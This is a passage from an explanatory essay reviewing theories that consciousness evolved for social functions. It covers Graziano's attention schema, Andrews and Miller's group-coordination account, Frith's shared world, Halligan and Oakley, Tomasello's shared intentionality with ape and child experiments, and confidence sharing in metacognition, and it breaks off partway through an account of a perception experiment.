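Kirsten Ziman and her colleagues at Princeton tested perception more directly. According to Gueguen and Lockwood's *Social psychology* (2023), the team showed 118 people, across eight experiments, films of a bright spot moving around a scene. In some films the spot followed the recorded gaze of an earlier viewer, and in others the researchers had altered the pattern. Participants could easily tell the two apart. They saw no face or eyes, so they must know something about how human attention typically moves. Ziman (2025), in *Modeling the Attention of Others*, reports that participants relied on a combination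 of visual cues.

Ziman hypothesizes that people model others' attention innately, but this result can't distinguish an inherited ability from one learned over years of watching people look at things. It also doesn't show that the ability helps people deal with each other. Gueguen and Lockwood say the next step is to find out whether people who do better at the task also understand others better in real social life.

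### Does the theory explain awareness or only the claim?

Graziano denies that any further fact of experience lies behind people's claims to be aware. He and Kastner argue from the fact that people can report being conscious. To make a report, a brain has to decide that something is present, and it can base that decision only on information. So whatever people are reporting when they say they have an inner experience must be information in the brain.

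Someone who believes in a further felt quality could agree that the report depends on information, and add that the information is about that quality. Graziano and Kastner anticipate this. They agree that the information is about something real that is not itself information, but say it is about attention. The two sides therefore disagree about whether anything besides attention underlies the report. A person's report can't settle this, because she would say the same thing on either view. Graziano and Kastner argue that the extra quality can be left out because it would explain nothing.

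Chris Frith, who also commented on the paper, agreed that consciousness has a social function but doubted that this theory had identified it. He pointed out that people work out where others are looking automatically, apparently without being aware of doing so, and asked what the feeling of being aware adds. Graziano and Webb accept that people can attribute awareness to someone without noticing. On their theory, being aware is having a sufficiently rich model of one's own attention, so the feeling is not an additional ingredient. But Frith's point still matters for step 2. If Abel's brain can track Bill's interest in the cup without Abel being aware of it, then the usefulness of tracking others does not explain why Abel is aware of anything. That explanation has to come from his model of his own attention.

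### Shared machinery and shared function

Even if future experiments confirm that the same brain region handles both one's own awareness and other people's, it would still be unclear which use selection favoured first, or whether it ever favoured the social one. A part's current function may not be the reason it evolved, as with the ostrich's feathers.

Graziano and Kastner consider whether the temporoparietal junction simply directs attention, with no specifically social role. They also consider an imaging study in which reasoning about beliefs and shifting attention activated overlapping areas with separate peaks. They reply that related functions tend to be close together in the cortex, so the closeness needs explaining even if the areas are partly distinct. This is a reason to think the functions are related now, but it is little evidence of how they evolved, since a social ability could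 have developed next to an existing attention system because it used that system.

If the machinery is shared, people who have difficulty understanding others should also have difficulty understanding themselves. Rogier Kievit and Hilde Geurts, in their comment on Graziano and Kastner, looked for evidence of this in research on autism. In one study, about half of autistic people had severe difficulty identifying their own emotions, compared with a tenth of the general population, which fits the prediction. But another study found that autistic people were no less empathetic than others once the researchers took this difficulty into account, and Kievit and Geurts judged the evidence equivocal. Most of it also concerns emotions, and a person who has trouble identifying her emotions can be just as aware of the objects around her as anyone else.

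Frith offered evidence that selection acted on how people read one another's attention. The white around the iris of a human eye makes it easy to see where someone is looking, and he argued that it evolved for the benefit of others rather than directly for the eye's owner. If so, human attention became easier to read because reading it was useful. But white eyes would help an onlooker whatever mechanism she used to interpret them, so they are not evidence that selection also reshaped the model by which she is aware of her own experience.

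## Feeling and shared perception as means of keeping a group together

Humphrey and Graziano both imagine an animal working out what another has on its mind. Andrews and Miller start with a simpler case, an animal that wants company. They propose that the original function of sentience was to help animals coordinate with their group. In their account, an animal felt bad when it drifted away from its companions or fell out of step with them, so it changed its behaviour, and it felt good once it was back. They think sentience has gained other functions since, and that consciousness turned towards the self only later, perhaps much later. This reverses Humphrey's 1982 order, in which people know their own feelings first and use them to understand others.

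### Why early groups might have fallen apart

On this account, animals lived in groups before any of them had feelings. Some animals of the Ediacaran, the period before the Cambrian, were fixed to the sea floor and so stayed near their relatives. Volcanic ash preserved a community of them at Mistaken Point in Newfoundland. Their few responses to the world were slow and direct, so neighbours in the same water would have behaved in much the same way.

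About 530 million years ago, in the Cambrian, animals acquired muscles and eyes that formed images, and neurons began to come between sensing and moving. An animal could now delay its response or base it on something it remembered. Suppose two animals notice the same smell. One has found food near that smell before and swims towards it, while the other was attacked near it and swims away. Earlier animals would both have drifted in the same direction. Andrews and Miller argue that such differences would have broken groups up just when new predators made groups most useful.

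Because being alone felt bad, animals had a reason to watch one another. When a companion did something unexpected, that felt bad too, and a watching animal could notice and adjust. Companions could help by making themselves easier to read, for example by showing their emotions, as people do when they blush.

Andrews and Miller take no position on how the first feeling arose. They suggest that early brains already fed information about an animal's movements back to its senses, so it could tell its own motion from motion in the world. A duplicate of that circuit may have become the first basis for sensory awareness, and selection may have kept it for its social benefits. Sentience would then be an exaptation, like Graziano's attention schema, but it would have become social almost at once, while the schema may have taken much longer to do so.

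Fossils can show that animals lay close together, but not that any of them minded being alone. The story also implies that feeling had other uses in the same period. Eyes and muscles made hunting possible, so a Cambrian animal had to cope with unpredictable predators as well as unpredictable companions. Feeling pain at a bite would have helped it whether or not it had a group. SciTechDaily's *Scientists identify the evolutionary purpose of consciousness* describes a rival view of this kind, in which Albert Newen and Carlos Montemayor propose that the earliest form of consciousness was an alarm that helped an organism survive threats to its life.

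### The evidence that company matters more than comfort

One of Andrews and Miller's three arguments is phylogenetic, meaning it is based on ancestry. They presume that consciousness is widespread among living animals and add that widespread traits are probably old. That would support a Cambrian date for consciousness, but a bodily alarm could be just as old.

Their second argument comes from neuroscience. In mammals, reptiles and fish, the brain regions that process social information overlap with a reward system that is important for emotion. The opioid system, which regulates pain, also influences many social behaviours. In humans, social rejection and the sight of someone else in pain can both activate areas that process pain, and painkillers can reduce the distress of watching another person suffer. This shows that social and bodily feeling are closely connected now. But social pain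 may have evolved from an older system for bodily pain, which would produce the same connections even though bodily pain came first.

The third argument extends one by William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist. James noticed that harmful things tend to hurt and beneficial things tend to feel good. If feelings had no effects, he argued, this match would be inexplicable, since burning might as well be delightful. The match also extends roughly to degree, so that passing gallstones hurts more than chapped lips and is more dangerous. Andrews and Miller point out that James focused on physical damage to the body, and that a list of pains by his contemporary Grant Allen leaves out losing a child or being abandoned by a lover. If sentience evolved to hold groups together, they reason, separation should be among the worst things an animal can feel, and animals should give up a great deal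 to avoid it. They cite these studies:

| Animal | What it did | What it gave up or put up with |
|---|---|---|
| Hamsters | Pushed heavy doors to reach company | Effort |
| Rats | Chose social contact over chocolate | A treat |
| Mice | Chose a cagemate over nesting material | Comfort |
| Infant monkeys | Preferred a soft dummy mother without milk to a wire one with milk | Food |
| Rhesus monkeys | Starved themselves rather than give another monkey a shock | Food |
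| Trout | Took increasingly strong shocks to approach another fish | Pain |
| Goldfish | Did not prefer company to avoiding a shock | Nothing |

Andrews and Miller conclude that animals of many species prefer bodily pain to social pain. Most of the studies don't test this, because they set company against effort, comfort or food. The dummy mother wasn't real company, though it may have felt like company to an infant. Only the fish experiment made animals choose between company and avoiding pain themselves, and the two species chose differently. Even the trout result shows only how much company matters today, not that it was the first thing any animal had feelings about.

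Rebecca Dunlop, Sarah Millsopp and Peter Laming carried out the fish experiment at Queen's University Belfast. According to Practical Fishkeeping's *Goldfish remember pain*, goldfish learned to avoid the parts of their tank where they received shocks and still avoided them at least 24 hours later. Trout responded similarly but strayed into those areas more often. Dunlop thought the avoidance was learned rather than a reflex.

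Researchers dispute whether the fish felt anything. Key (2015) argues that fish lack the neural architecture that lets mammals and birds feel pain. In *Fish. Nociception and pain*, a volume for the Swiss federal ethics committee EKAH, a biologist and a philosopher both believe that trout and goldfish can feel it, the philosopher with more confidence. If Key is right, the trout accepted a trade-off for company without suffering, and the experiment provides no evidence about sentience.

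### Two proposed tests

Andrews and Miller suggest ways to test on living animals whether consciousness evolved to keep groups together. If it did, social sights and sounds should attract more attention than others, even in species that biologists consider non-social. Animals should also learn faster from social cues or remember them better. Researchers could also flash one image straight after another, which can stop people from seeing the first. A face should be harder to hide this way than a house, and better at hiding other images. Most of the existing evidence comes from humans and other mammals.

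The other test is whether other species also see agents where there are none. People watching simple shapes move around a screen tend to see them as chasing or bullying each other. If all animals are tuned to social life, many species should make similar mistakes. Darwin described his dog reacting to a parasol moving in the wind, and later experiments suggest that dogs treat some moving objects as alive. But in one study, researchers found no sign that rhesus monkeys attributed mental states to moving shapes.

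Positive results would show that social information matters to many animals, which other theories also allow. An animal that mistakes a parasol for an intruder may be watching for predators rather than companions. Neither test would show that the animal felt anything, since selection could produce a brain that notices faces without feeling anything. Negative results across many species would be more informative, because they would contradict the hypothesis's main prediction.

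### Does staying together take feeling?

A shoal could stay together without feeling. Each fish would need only a signal that grew stronger as its neighbours moved away and made it turn back towards them. Few people think bacteria feel loneliness, yet Andrews and Miller themselves count them among the organisms that live in groups.

They would reply that such fixed responses stopped working once animals became flexible. A Cambrian animal had to learn which movements meant that its companions were about to turn, and to decide whether food was worth leaving them for. Feeling might help it decide by putting company and food on one scale, the benefit Brown and Birch attribute to valence. But the same scale would be just as useful for weighing food against danger, so this is a reason for any flexible animal to have feelings, including one that lived alone. Andrews and Miller accept that a species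 that became solitary would stay conscious, because consciousness would by then have other uses.

Wanting company is also different from caring about one's companions. Suppose a sardine feels bad alone and swims back to the shoal. It is safer there partly because the next predator may eat its neighbour instead. The feeling keeps the group together and may save the sardine's life, but it doesn't help the neighbour.

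The rhesus monkeys that went hungry come closest to showing a prosocial motive. But *Shock to a conspecific as an aversive stimulus* is the title of the paper on them, and they may simply have found another monkey's distress unpleasant to witness. Unlike a monkey that only disliked witnessing the shocks, one that cared about the other would want them to stop even after it could no longer see or hear them. The same question arises for humans, because painkillers can dull people's distress at others' pain, and people may help sufferers partly to relieve that distress.

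### Frith's shared world

Andrews and Miller think feeling makes animals look at one another. Chris Frith thinks perception helps animals coordinate even when they aren't trying to communicate. He means the ordinary, unreflective experience of the surrounding world, which he thinks many animals have.

*Sharing the World* (Frith, 2025) begins with the fact that a room doesn't seem to move when a person turns her head, although its image sweeps across her eyes. When the brain commands a movement, it also sends a signal to its sensory areas so that they can allow for the resulting change in input. Even the worm *C. elegans* does this. A touch on its front end normally makes it back away, but moving forwards causes such touches too, and the signal stops the worm from retreating every time it advances. More complex brains use the signal to help build a stable map of where things are in relation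 to one another rather than to the viewer.

Frith links this kind of map to conscious experience through DF, a patient with brain damage who isn't aware of the shapes of objects. She can't name an object she sees or say which way it is turned, but she shapes her hand correctly when she reaches for it. In a later experiment, she could judge which of two dots was nearer to her finger but had trouble judging which was nearer to a cross. She seems to have lost both the viewer-independent map of shapes and the experience of them. We can't tell from one patient which loss caused the other, or whether a third problem caused both.

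Because the world stays still when we move, it seems to exist independently of us, and so to limit what everyone can do. Nine-month-old infants already expect this. After watching a ball repeatedly jump over a barrier to reach another ball, they are surprised if the first ball keeps jumping once the barrier is gone.

Observers can learn about the world from how others move. If a man walking across a moor suddenly swerves, the woman behind him may guess that the ground ahead is boggy. She doesn't have to think about his beliefs, and he may not know she is there. Later he may learn from watching her. Because both are mapping the same moor, their mental maps become more alike as they become more accurate. Frith calls the result common knowledge, though the term usually also requires that each person knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows this, and so on. He argues that people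 who already have the same map can avoid that endless series.

The shared map makes it easier to act together, because people acting together must fit their movements to one another in space. But people can share the map without knowing what the others will choose. Two people who meet in a corridor may both know its layout and still step to the same side. They can resolve this with a gesture or a word, and people can improve joint decisions by telling each other how sure they are, but these are deliberate ways of sharing information.

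Frith also cites an experiment by Seow and Fleming, in which people were better at detecting an object when they believed that someone else was looking at it too. So company can affect perception, but here the effect depended on a belief about what someone else was looking at, while the walkers' maps are supposed to converge without any such belief.

Two robot vacuum cleaners that map the same flat will produce nearly the same floor plan, though hardly anyone thinks they experience the flat. So two systems can converge on the same model of the world without experience. Frith adds that a perception must also seem real, and borrows the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's proposal that a further brain process marks a perception as real by estimating how accurate it is. But Lau models this process on a pair of artificial networks, one that learns to produce convincing faces and one that learns to detect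 fakes, so a system without feeling could presumably do it too.

Frith's remarks on language models suggest the same conclusion. He thinks they have plausibly learned the map of meanings that people share, which is why people can have useful conversations with them, and he leaves open whether they are conscious. He stresses that they lack a point of view of their own, whereas each person sees the shared map from a particular place in it. He thinks people coordinate by combining the shared map with their own point of view. Yet a robot vacuum cleaner also keeps track of its own position on its map. In his comment on Graziano, Frith asked what the feeling of being aware adds to tracking other people's gaze, and the same question applies to tracking one's own position.

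He claims only that coordination had to come before cooperation could evolve. A shared map is useful to enemies too. For example, a fox chasing a rabbit may run straight for the gap in the hedge because it knows the rabbit can't get through anywhere else.

### Halligan and Oakley on sharing mental content

In *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine*, the psychologists Halligan and Oakley (2021) divide consciousness into a "personal narrative" (a running selection of a person's thoughts, perceptions and intentions) and the subjective awareness that accompanies it. On their account, non-conscious brain systems produce the narrative and select which parts to pass on to others. They accept that the awareness has no effect on anything.

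Suppose a farmer notices that the river is high and tells his brother he is afraid it will flood, so the brother moves the sheep. On this view, the farmer's brain produced the worry, put it into his narrative and made him speak. The sheep are safe because he told his brother, and his feeling afraid contributed nothing. Over generations, people who share their narratives build up a common store of skills and ideas. Halligan and Oakley say that this sharing, "not personal awareness *per se*", gives people the evolutionary advantage.

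People who argue that awareness has no effects cite cases like blindsight, and experiments in which brain activity preparing a movement begins before people report intending to move. These findings show that much of what people attribute to conscious control happens without it, but not that awareness never affects anything. Awareness that comes too late to start a finger movement might still affect what someone decides the next day.

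Their claim about evolution is hard to combine with this conclusion. In a popular article, reprinted by Neuroscience News as *Consciousness Evolved for Social Survival, Not Individual Benefit*, they write that consciousness evolved to help people broadcast their ideas and feelings. But if awareness has no effects, selection can't have favoured it for helping people broadcast. Halligan and Oakley compare awareness to the redness of blood, a by-product of the chemistry that carries oxygen. So the consistent version of their theory is that selection favoured the narrative and the ability to share it, and the felt side was a by-product. Reportable thoughts would then have a social function, but phenomenal consciousness wouldn't.

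They also insist that subjective experience is real. Graziano's question of why people say they are conscious is awkward for them, because if experience has no effects, it can't be the reason they believe in it or write papers about it.

The two versions of the argument differ on who benefits from this sharing. The popular article suggests that it may help the wider species. The longer version, Interalia's *A social evolutionary purpose for consciousness*, which was not peer reviewed, draws on the idea that culture can also spread by helping some people outcompete others in their group, or some groups outcompete their rivals. These benefits can conflict. A tribe that is good at sharing plans may use them to drive its neighbours off their land, and Halligan and Oakley acknowledge that competition between social ideas has led to war.

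Being able to share thoughts doesn't make people kind or even honest. A con man who phones a widow shares a carefully edited part of his narrative with her. In Interalia, Halligan and Oakley list behaviour aimed at others' welfare, and the punishment of people who don't show it, among the traits that evolved genetically and then developed alongside culture. They don't trace either trait to awareness.

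## Shared intentionality and dependence on partners

Michael Tomasello thinks that early humans began to care how their partners fared because they could no longer get enough food without one another. A sardine in a shoal, by contrast, has no reason to mind if a predator eats its neighbour. In Tomasello's account, early humans also became able to form a goal together, each knowing that the other shared it. He calls this ability, combined with concern for one's partners, shared intentionality.

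His theory explains a way of thinking and a motive, but not phenomenal consciousness. It also does not explain awareness of the world or the simpler kinds of mindreading, since he holds that other apes understand goals and perceptions.

Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, propose that cooperation evolved in two stages. At first people foraged in twos and threes, and their sense of being a "we" ended when the trip did. Later, whole societies came to think of themselves as a "we", with shared conventions and norms. Tomasello calls the small-scale "we" joint intentionality and the group-wide one collective intentionality. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, think the first stage probably began about two million years ago and the second about 150,000 years ago.

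### The stag hunt

Tomasello models the small-scale stage with a problem from game theory. Two people are hunting hares separately when they both see a stag. Neither can kill it alone, and each will lose his hare if he goes after it. Suppose a hare feeds a hunter for one day and half a stag feeds him for four.

| | The other hunts the stag | The other hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt the stag** | 4 days' food for you, 4 for him | 0 for you, 1 for him |
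| **You hunt hares** | 1 for you, 0 for him | 1 for you, 1 for him |

If both go for the stag, neither gains by going back to his hare, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The risk in a stag hunt is that the other hunter won't come. A hunter who thinks his partner will come with probability *p* can expect 4*p* days' food from the stag, so he should go if *p* is above a quarter. If the hare were worth three days' food, *p* would have to be above three-quarters.

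Tomasello and colleagues describe an experiment in which two chimpanzees each had some food that she would lose by leaving it. Better food then appeared that they could get only by working together. When a partner was present, chimpanzees went straight for the better food about 90% of the time, without signalling or checking that the partner was coming. This makes sense for an animal that lives mostly on fruit and gives up little by joining a monkey hunt. Tomasello and colleagues think early humans came to risk more, because the climate had grown cooler and drier and ground-dwelling monkeys were competing with humans for plants. Humans may have turned to carcasses that other animals had killed, which took several people to defend, and later to hunting large animals.

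With more at stake, hunters had to agree before they set off. Each had to want to hunt with the other, and each had to know that the other knew this. The two people in Frith's corridor have the same map but no such agreement. A joint goal also creates roles, such as driving the animal or waiting with a spear. Tomasello thinks people picture the whole activity as if from above, with roles that either partner could fill. Young children who swap roles already know what to do from watching their partner, but chimpanzees seemingly don't.

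The hunters then have to divide the meat. Chimpanzees will pull in a platform together when the food on it lies in two piles, but when it lies in one, the dominant animal often takes everything and the other stops helping. Tomasello and colleagues argue that early humans avoided this by choosing their partners. Nobody would want to hunt with someone who took all the meat or hung back from danger, so selection favoured people who shared fairly and coordinated well. They think hanging back was a minor problem at first, because a hunt that needed everyone would fail if anyone did it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny replied that even in a tiny team, each hunter would rather someone else stood closest to the leopard.

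### When helping a partner pays

Suppose Ruth and Sam hunt together, and Sam falls ill one winter. Ruth can nurse him and share her food, but she will have less for herself. Tomasello and colleagues propose that because she needs Sam for later hunts, his welfare is part of her own interest. They call this the interdependence hypothesis, and they borrow a condition from Roberts's "Stakeholder" model to express it. Selection favours helping when

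*sB* > *C*

Here *C* is the number of expected offspring the helper loses by helping, and *B* is the number the partner gains. The stake, *s*, is how much the partner's welfare affects the helper's own reproduction. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with the stake in place of relatedness.

Suppose Ruth's help would raise Sam's expected offspring by 1 and lower hers by 0.2. If she has no other good hunting partner, her stake in him might be 0.3. Then *sB* is 0.3, more than the 0.2 she loses, so she benefits overall from helping. If several other people hunt as well as he does, her stake might be only 0.1, and she would lose more than she gained by helping him.

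This differs from trading favours, because Sam repays Ruth by hunting with her, which he would do anyway to feed himself. Ruth would still be better off if someone else nursed him, and Tomasello and colleagues accept that their hypothesis doesn't remove the temptation to leave the nursing to others. They point out that it also exists among relatives, since a man would rather his sister looked after their sick brother.

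They also imagine two thieves, one who can pick locks and one who can crack safes, who can get food only by stealing together. Neither would betray the other to the police, because he would starve without his partner. Their dependence makes them loyal to each other but does no good for the people they rob.

The condition describes what selection rewards but doesn't specify Ruth's motive for helping Sam. She might calculate that she will need him in spring, or she might be fond of him and hate to see him hungry. Only the fondness is a prosocial motive. Tomasello thinks that people came to want to help the partners they depended on, but selection would also favour people who helped because they correctly calculated that they would need their partners later.

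### From partners to groups

Tomasello and colleagues attribute some norms, such as those that make people ashamed of wearing the wrong clothes to a wedding, to larger groups and competition between them rather than to hunting in pairs. People in a large group often had to work with strangers, and they could tell who would make a good partner by whether that person talked, cooked and fished as they did. These customs became conventions that everyone expected everyone else to follow.

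Judgements of partners grew into norms in the same way. If everyone knows how to smoke out bees, and everyone goes without honey when someone does it badly, anyone can criticise that person. People also apply such norms to themselves. A man who steals honey may enjoy eating it and still feel guilty, because he judges himself as the group would. Three-year-olds already object when someone breaks the rules of a game, and they often say what people should do.

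Sterelny doubted the order of events because he thought signs of group identity appeared perhaps 75,000 years ago, while groups became large enough for cooperation with strangers to be a real problem only with farming. Tomasello and colleagues answered that estimates from brain size suggest human groups began growing long before farming.

### Comparing children with apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or telling which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what someone was trying to do. The table gives the average proportion of correct responses.

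| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, overall | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social, overall | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special social skills rather than more intelligence of every kind. But without social learning, which was tested in only three trials, the gap between children's and chimpanzees' social scores falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also beat the apes at inferring hidden causes, for example from the noise a container made. Herrmann and colleagues grant that this ability may be more basic than the social skills, with minds being one kind of hidden cause. None of the tests measured whether a child or an ape cared about anyone.

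In *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees* (Hamann, Warneken and colleagues, 2011), two children pulled a rope together to bring four marbles within reach, and the apparatus gave three to one child and one to the other. Three-year-olds with three marbles were more likely to hand one over after pulling together than after working separately or finding the marbles already there. Two-year-olds showed this difference in the first study but not in the second. In a third study, which tested only children who understood that this was the last game, three-year-olds evened out the marbles in 75% of cases after working together and in 25% after working side by side.

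Hamann and colleagues then tested 12 chimpanzees, each with two partners, using grapes and a see-saw. When the lucky animal could tip the extra grape either way, it never gave the grape to its partner. When it couldn't get the grape for itself, it let its partner have it in 17% of trials. Working together made no significant difference in any version of the test. Hamann told Science News, in *Kids share, chimps stash*, that the animals thoroughly understood the device.

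The last-game study shows that the children weren't just keeping a partner happy for the next round. But each pair came from the same kindergarten, so a child who kept all three marbles still had to play with the other one afterwards. Melis and colleagues (2016) found that children took turns at getting a reward and chimpanzees didn't, but they pointed out that turn-taking requires only the judgement that a partner needs a reason to continue. Hepach and colleagues (2019), in *Chimpanzees help others with what they want*, offer better evidence about motive, because they distinguish giving others what they want from giving them what they need. Someone who brings a feverish friend water when he asks for whisky is thinking of the friend's good. On their account, children give others what they need, while chimpanzees give them what they want.

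### Do apes have joint goals?

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*, had an adult start a joint task or game and then stop taking part. Every child, aged 18 to 24 months, tried at least once to get the adult to rejoin. None of the chimpanzees did, but there were only three, all young.

Later experiments with more apes produced a different result. *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, a 2025 study of 23 bonobos and chimpanzees, describes a tug-of-war in which the human player suddenly stopped. More than 60% of the adult apes signalled to him on the first trial, but none of the infant bonobos did. The age of the three chimpanzees in the earlier experiment may therefore have mattered as much as their species. Apes also seem to take leave of one another. In *Evidence of joint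 commitment in great apes' natural joint actions*, researchers interrupted bonobos that were grooming. Some signalled to their partners before leaving, and they did so more often if the partner ranked above them or was not a close companion, much as people are more polite to a boss than to a friend.

Tomasello replies in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* that an ape that resumes grooming may simply want more grooming, which would show a preference rather than a commitment. People show commitment by giving something up to keep the joint activity going. Children met this standard in a study that Tomasello and colleagues cite, where they kept working until their partner had a reward even though they already had their own, but chimpanzees did not. The same standard also weakens the 2006 result, because a toddler who beckons to an adult may just want the game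 to continue.

Wild chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups. Observers in the Taï Forest described drivers, blockers and ambushers, which sounds like a joint goal with roles. Tomasello thinks that each hunter goes where it has the best chance of catching the monkey, given where the others are, and that the roles emerge from these choices. Ian Gilby, who studies wild chimpanzees in Tanzania and Uganda, agrees. He found that hunts were more likely when one of a few particular males was there to start them, perhaps because his attack made it safer for the others to join in. Hunters with a joint goal would surround the monkey too, so their positions alone can't show whether they share one. Tomasello's stronger evidence is that nobody has reported chimpanzees using a call or gesture specifically to organise a hunt.

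Gilby and the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes objected that the stag hunt fits chimpanzees badly, because the figs are still there if the hunt fails. Tomasello and colleagues replied that the game is a metaphor, and that the hunter could be giving up energy, safety or time. Their reply preserves the comparison but makes it less informative, because almost every activity takes time. Their account of early humans depends on the sacrifice having been large, and they admit that the fossil and archaeological record is far from definitive.

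### The animals and children in the laboratory

The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres, and humans designed and ran the tests. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether apes interacted with humans or their own species. The apes were also bolder than the children with new people and objects, so nervousness is unlikely to explain the gap, but captivity may change animals in other ways. *Higher social tolerance in wild versus captive common marmosets* concludes that marmosets, small monkeys that raise their young cooperatively, tolerate one another more in the wild, where they depend more on one another. The result supports Tomasello's idea that dependence encourages tolerance, and suggests that studies of captive animals may underestimate how well a species cooperates.

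Most of the direct comparisons used German children, so they can't show what all children do. Tomasello and colleagues point out that no human society gets its food by scrambling for it as other apes do. *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* also cites evidence from several societies that people give more in economic games when their way of life requires more coordination. That fits the interdependence hypothesis, but people could learn such generosity from daily life, and the experiments with three-year-olds can't rule this out.

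Some helping also seems older than human foraging. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children*, found that chimpanzees would use a newly learned skill to help an unrelated chimpanzee reach food. Tomasello, who took part in that study, argues that humans help far more often and in more kinds of situation, and that chimpanzees help others get food only when the helper can't get the food itself. Some critics think he still draws too sharp a line between humans and chimpanzees.

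*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality* (Sauciuc and Persson, 2023) reviews data on mindreading, prosocial behaviour and imitation that challenge Tomasello's picture of apes as purely individualistic.

### Why infants share attention

Infants are harder for the theory to explain. They start sharing their interest in objects with adults at about nine months, many years before they hunt. Tomasello says young apes never share interest this way. Hawkes, following the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy, argues that the ability first helped infants. Human mothers relied on helpers and had their next baby before the last could feed itself, so a child who could engage adults got more care.

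In 2012, Tomasello and colleagues answered that adult skills take time to develop. Five years later, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera called that answer inadequate and combined the two accounts, arguing that shared child-rearing and shared foraging evolved together. Skills that helped infants win care spread into adult life, and skills that helped adults work together began to appear earlier in childhood. They still think that only adult problems of coordination can explain conventions and institutions, because infants don't need anything so complicated to win attention.

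*A Shared Intentionality Account of Uniquely Human Social Bonding* (2023), by Tomasello and Wouter Wolf, restates the theory and extends it to how humans form bonds. It still begins with shrinking forests and competition for food, which forced people to rely on what they could get only together. In *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, Hawkes repeats a more general objection that the present benefits of cooperation can't explain why it evolved in humans and not in chimpanzees, because selection doesn't look ahead. Tomasello's answer has to be the change in food supply, which experiments on living children and apes can't test.

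### The self-model and the motive to help

On Tomasello's theory, selection favours one kind of self-model for social reasons, as step 2 requires. A hunter who pictures the hunt from above has to include himself in the picture, and someone who worries about his reputation has to represent how he looks to others. A solitary animal would have little use for either kind of self-representation.

Joint attention may also connect his theory with Graziano's. If a child and her father look at a bird together, and each knows that the other is looking, then each has to represent his or her own attention as something the other can follow. Selection for this ability could have reshaped an older model of attention for social life, a change for which Graziano's version of step 2 lacks evidence. But the experiments with children and apes don't test whether joint attention uses the machinery that makes people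 aware. Joint attention would also have arisen long after the awareness that Graziano attributes to birds and mammals.

Tomasello gives step 3, the claim that the benefit lay in cooperation, more support than Humphrey or Graziano does, because he explains why selection would reward fair and helpful partners. He doesn't deny that chimpanzees read their rivals well when competing for food; his claim is about what humans added.

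However, the self-model and the concern for others come from different parts of his theory. Hunters need to represent themselves to agree on a plan and divide the roles. Ruth has a reason to nurse Sam because she depends on him, and the condition *sB* > *C* can hold whether or not she has a model of herself. An animal could satisfy it through simple affection for a mate. And someone with an excellent model of himself and his partner has no stake in that partner's welfare if he can easily find another partner.

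## Self-monitoring as a means of sharing confidence

Tomasello's hunters have to agree on a goal, but they can still disagree about the facts. Suppose two are after the same deer, and one thinks its tracks lead uphill while the other thinks they lead to the river. If each can say how sure he is, they can follow the one who got the better look. To say how sure he is, a hunter has to represent something about his own mind, so his confidence is part of a self-model. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, propose that people can report how sure they are because such reports help people act together.

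This theory is about metacognition, particularly the kind people can put into words. Frith, who helped develop it, thinks this reflective kind of consciousness is probably unique to humans, unlike the ordinary perception of a shared world. Shea and colleagues don't speculate about how the evolution of this metacognition relates to the emergence of consciousness, so their theory leaves the felt side of experience unexplained.

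### Why report a doubt?

A brain can monitor itself without the person noticing. Skilled typists, for example, slow down slightly after errors they don't know they have made. Monitoring can also happen within a group of neurons, which might represent the length of a line by how fast they fire on average. If their rates vary widely, the estimate is unreliable, and the brain can give it less influence. Shea and colleagues count this as metacognition because the brain is using information about how well one of its own processes is working.

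Many animals monitor themselves too. Researchers give an animal a task, such as telling two similar images apart, and let it skip a trial in return for a small but certain reward. Rats, monkeys and pigeons skip more often when the task is hard. In some animals, brain activity matches these choices more closely than the difficulty of the image does, so the animals seem to respond to an inner signal. But simple reward learning could produce this behaviour, because an animal might learn to skip whenever the signal occurs without understanding what it means.

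Automatic monitoring works so well that it is puzzling why people also have a slow, conscious kind. Shea and colleagues point out that a hunter's brain can use the disagreement among its own neurons, but has no direct access to the disagreement in his companion's brain. To combine what they know, each hunter has to select some of this information and express it. They then have to decide how to respond, for example by ignoring the less confident hunter or going back for another look. People also pass on strategies for later use. Someone who runs out of answers when asked to name animals can learn from others to think of farm animals first and then pets.

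In Humphrey's theory, the inner eye lets Tom work out how jealous Daniel must feel. In Shea and colleagues' theory, self-knowledge lets Tom tell Daniel something about himself, such as how clearly Tom saw a rabbit.

They distinguish three versions of their claim. The modest version is that reportable metacognition helps people to coordinate now. A bolder version is that it evolved for this purpose, and that people's use of it to control their own behaviour came later, as a side effect. The most radical version is that the whole system of slow, conscious reasoning evolved to share this kind of information. Only the modest version is about causal-role function, which experiments on living people can test directly.

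### Two people and a faint target

The best-known experiments are in *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010). Pairs of participants saw two displays, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Each display contained six striped patches arranged in a ring, and in one of the displays one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each participant privately decided which display contained that patch, and then the pair compared answers. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision. In most of the experiments, the researchers then told them the correct answer.

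The researchers measured each person's sensitivity by how sharply their choices changed as the odd patch became easier to see. They did the same for the joint decisions, as if the pair were a single observer.

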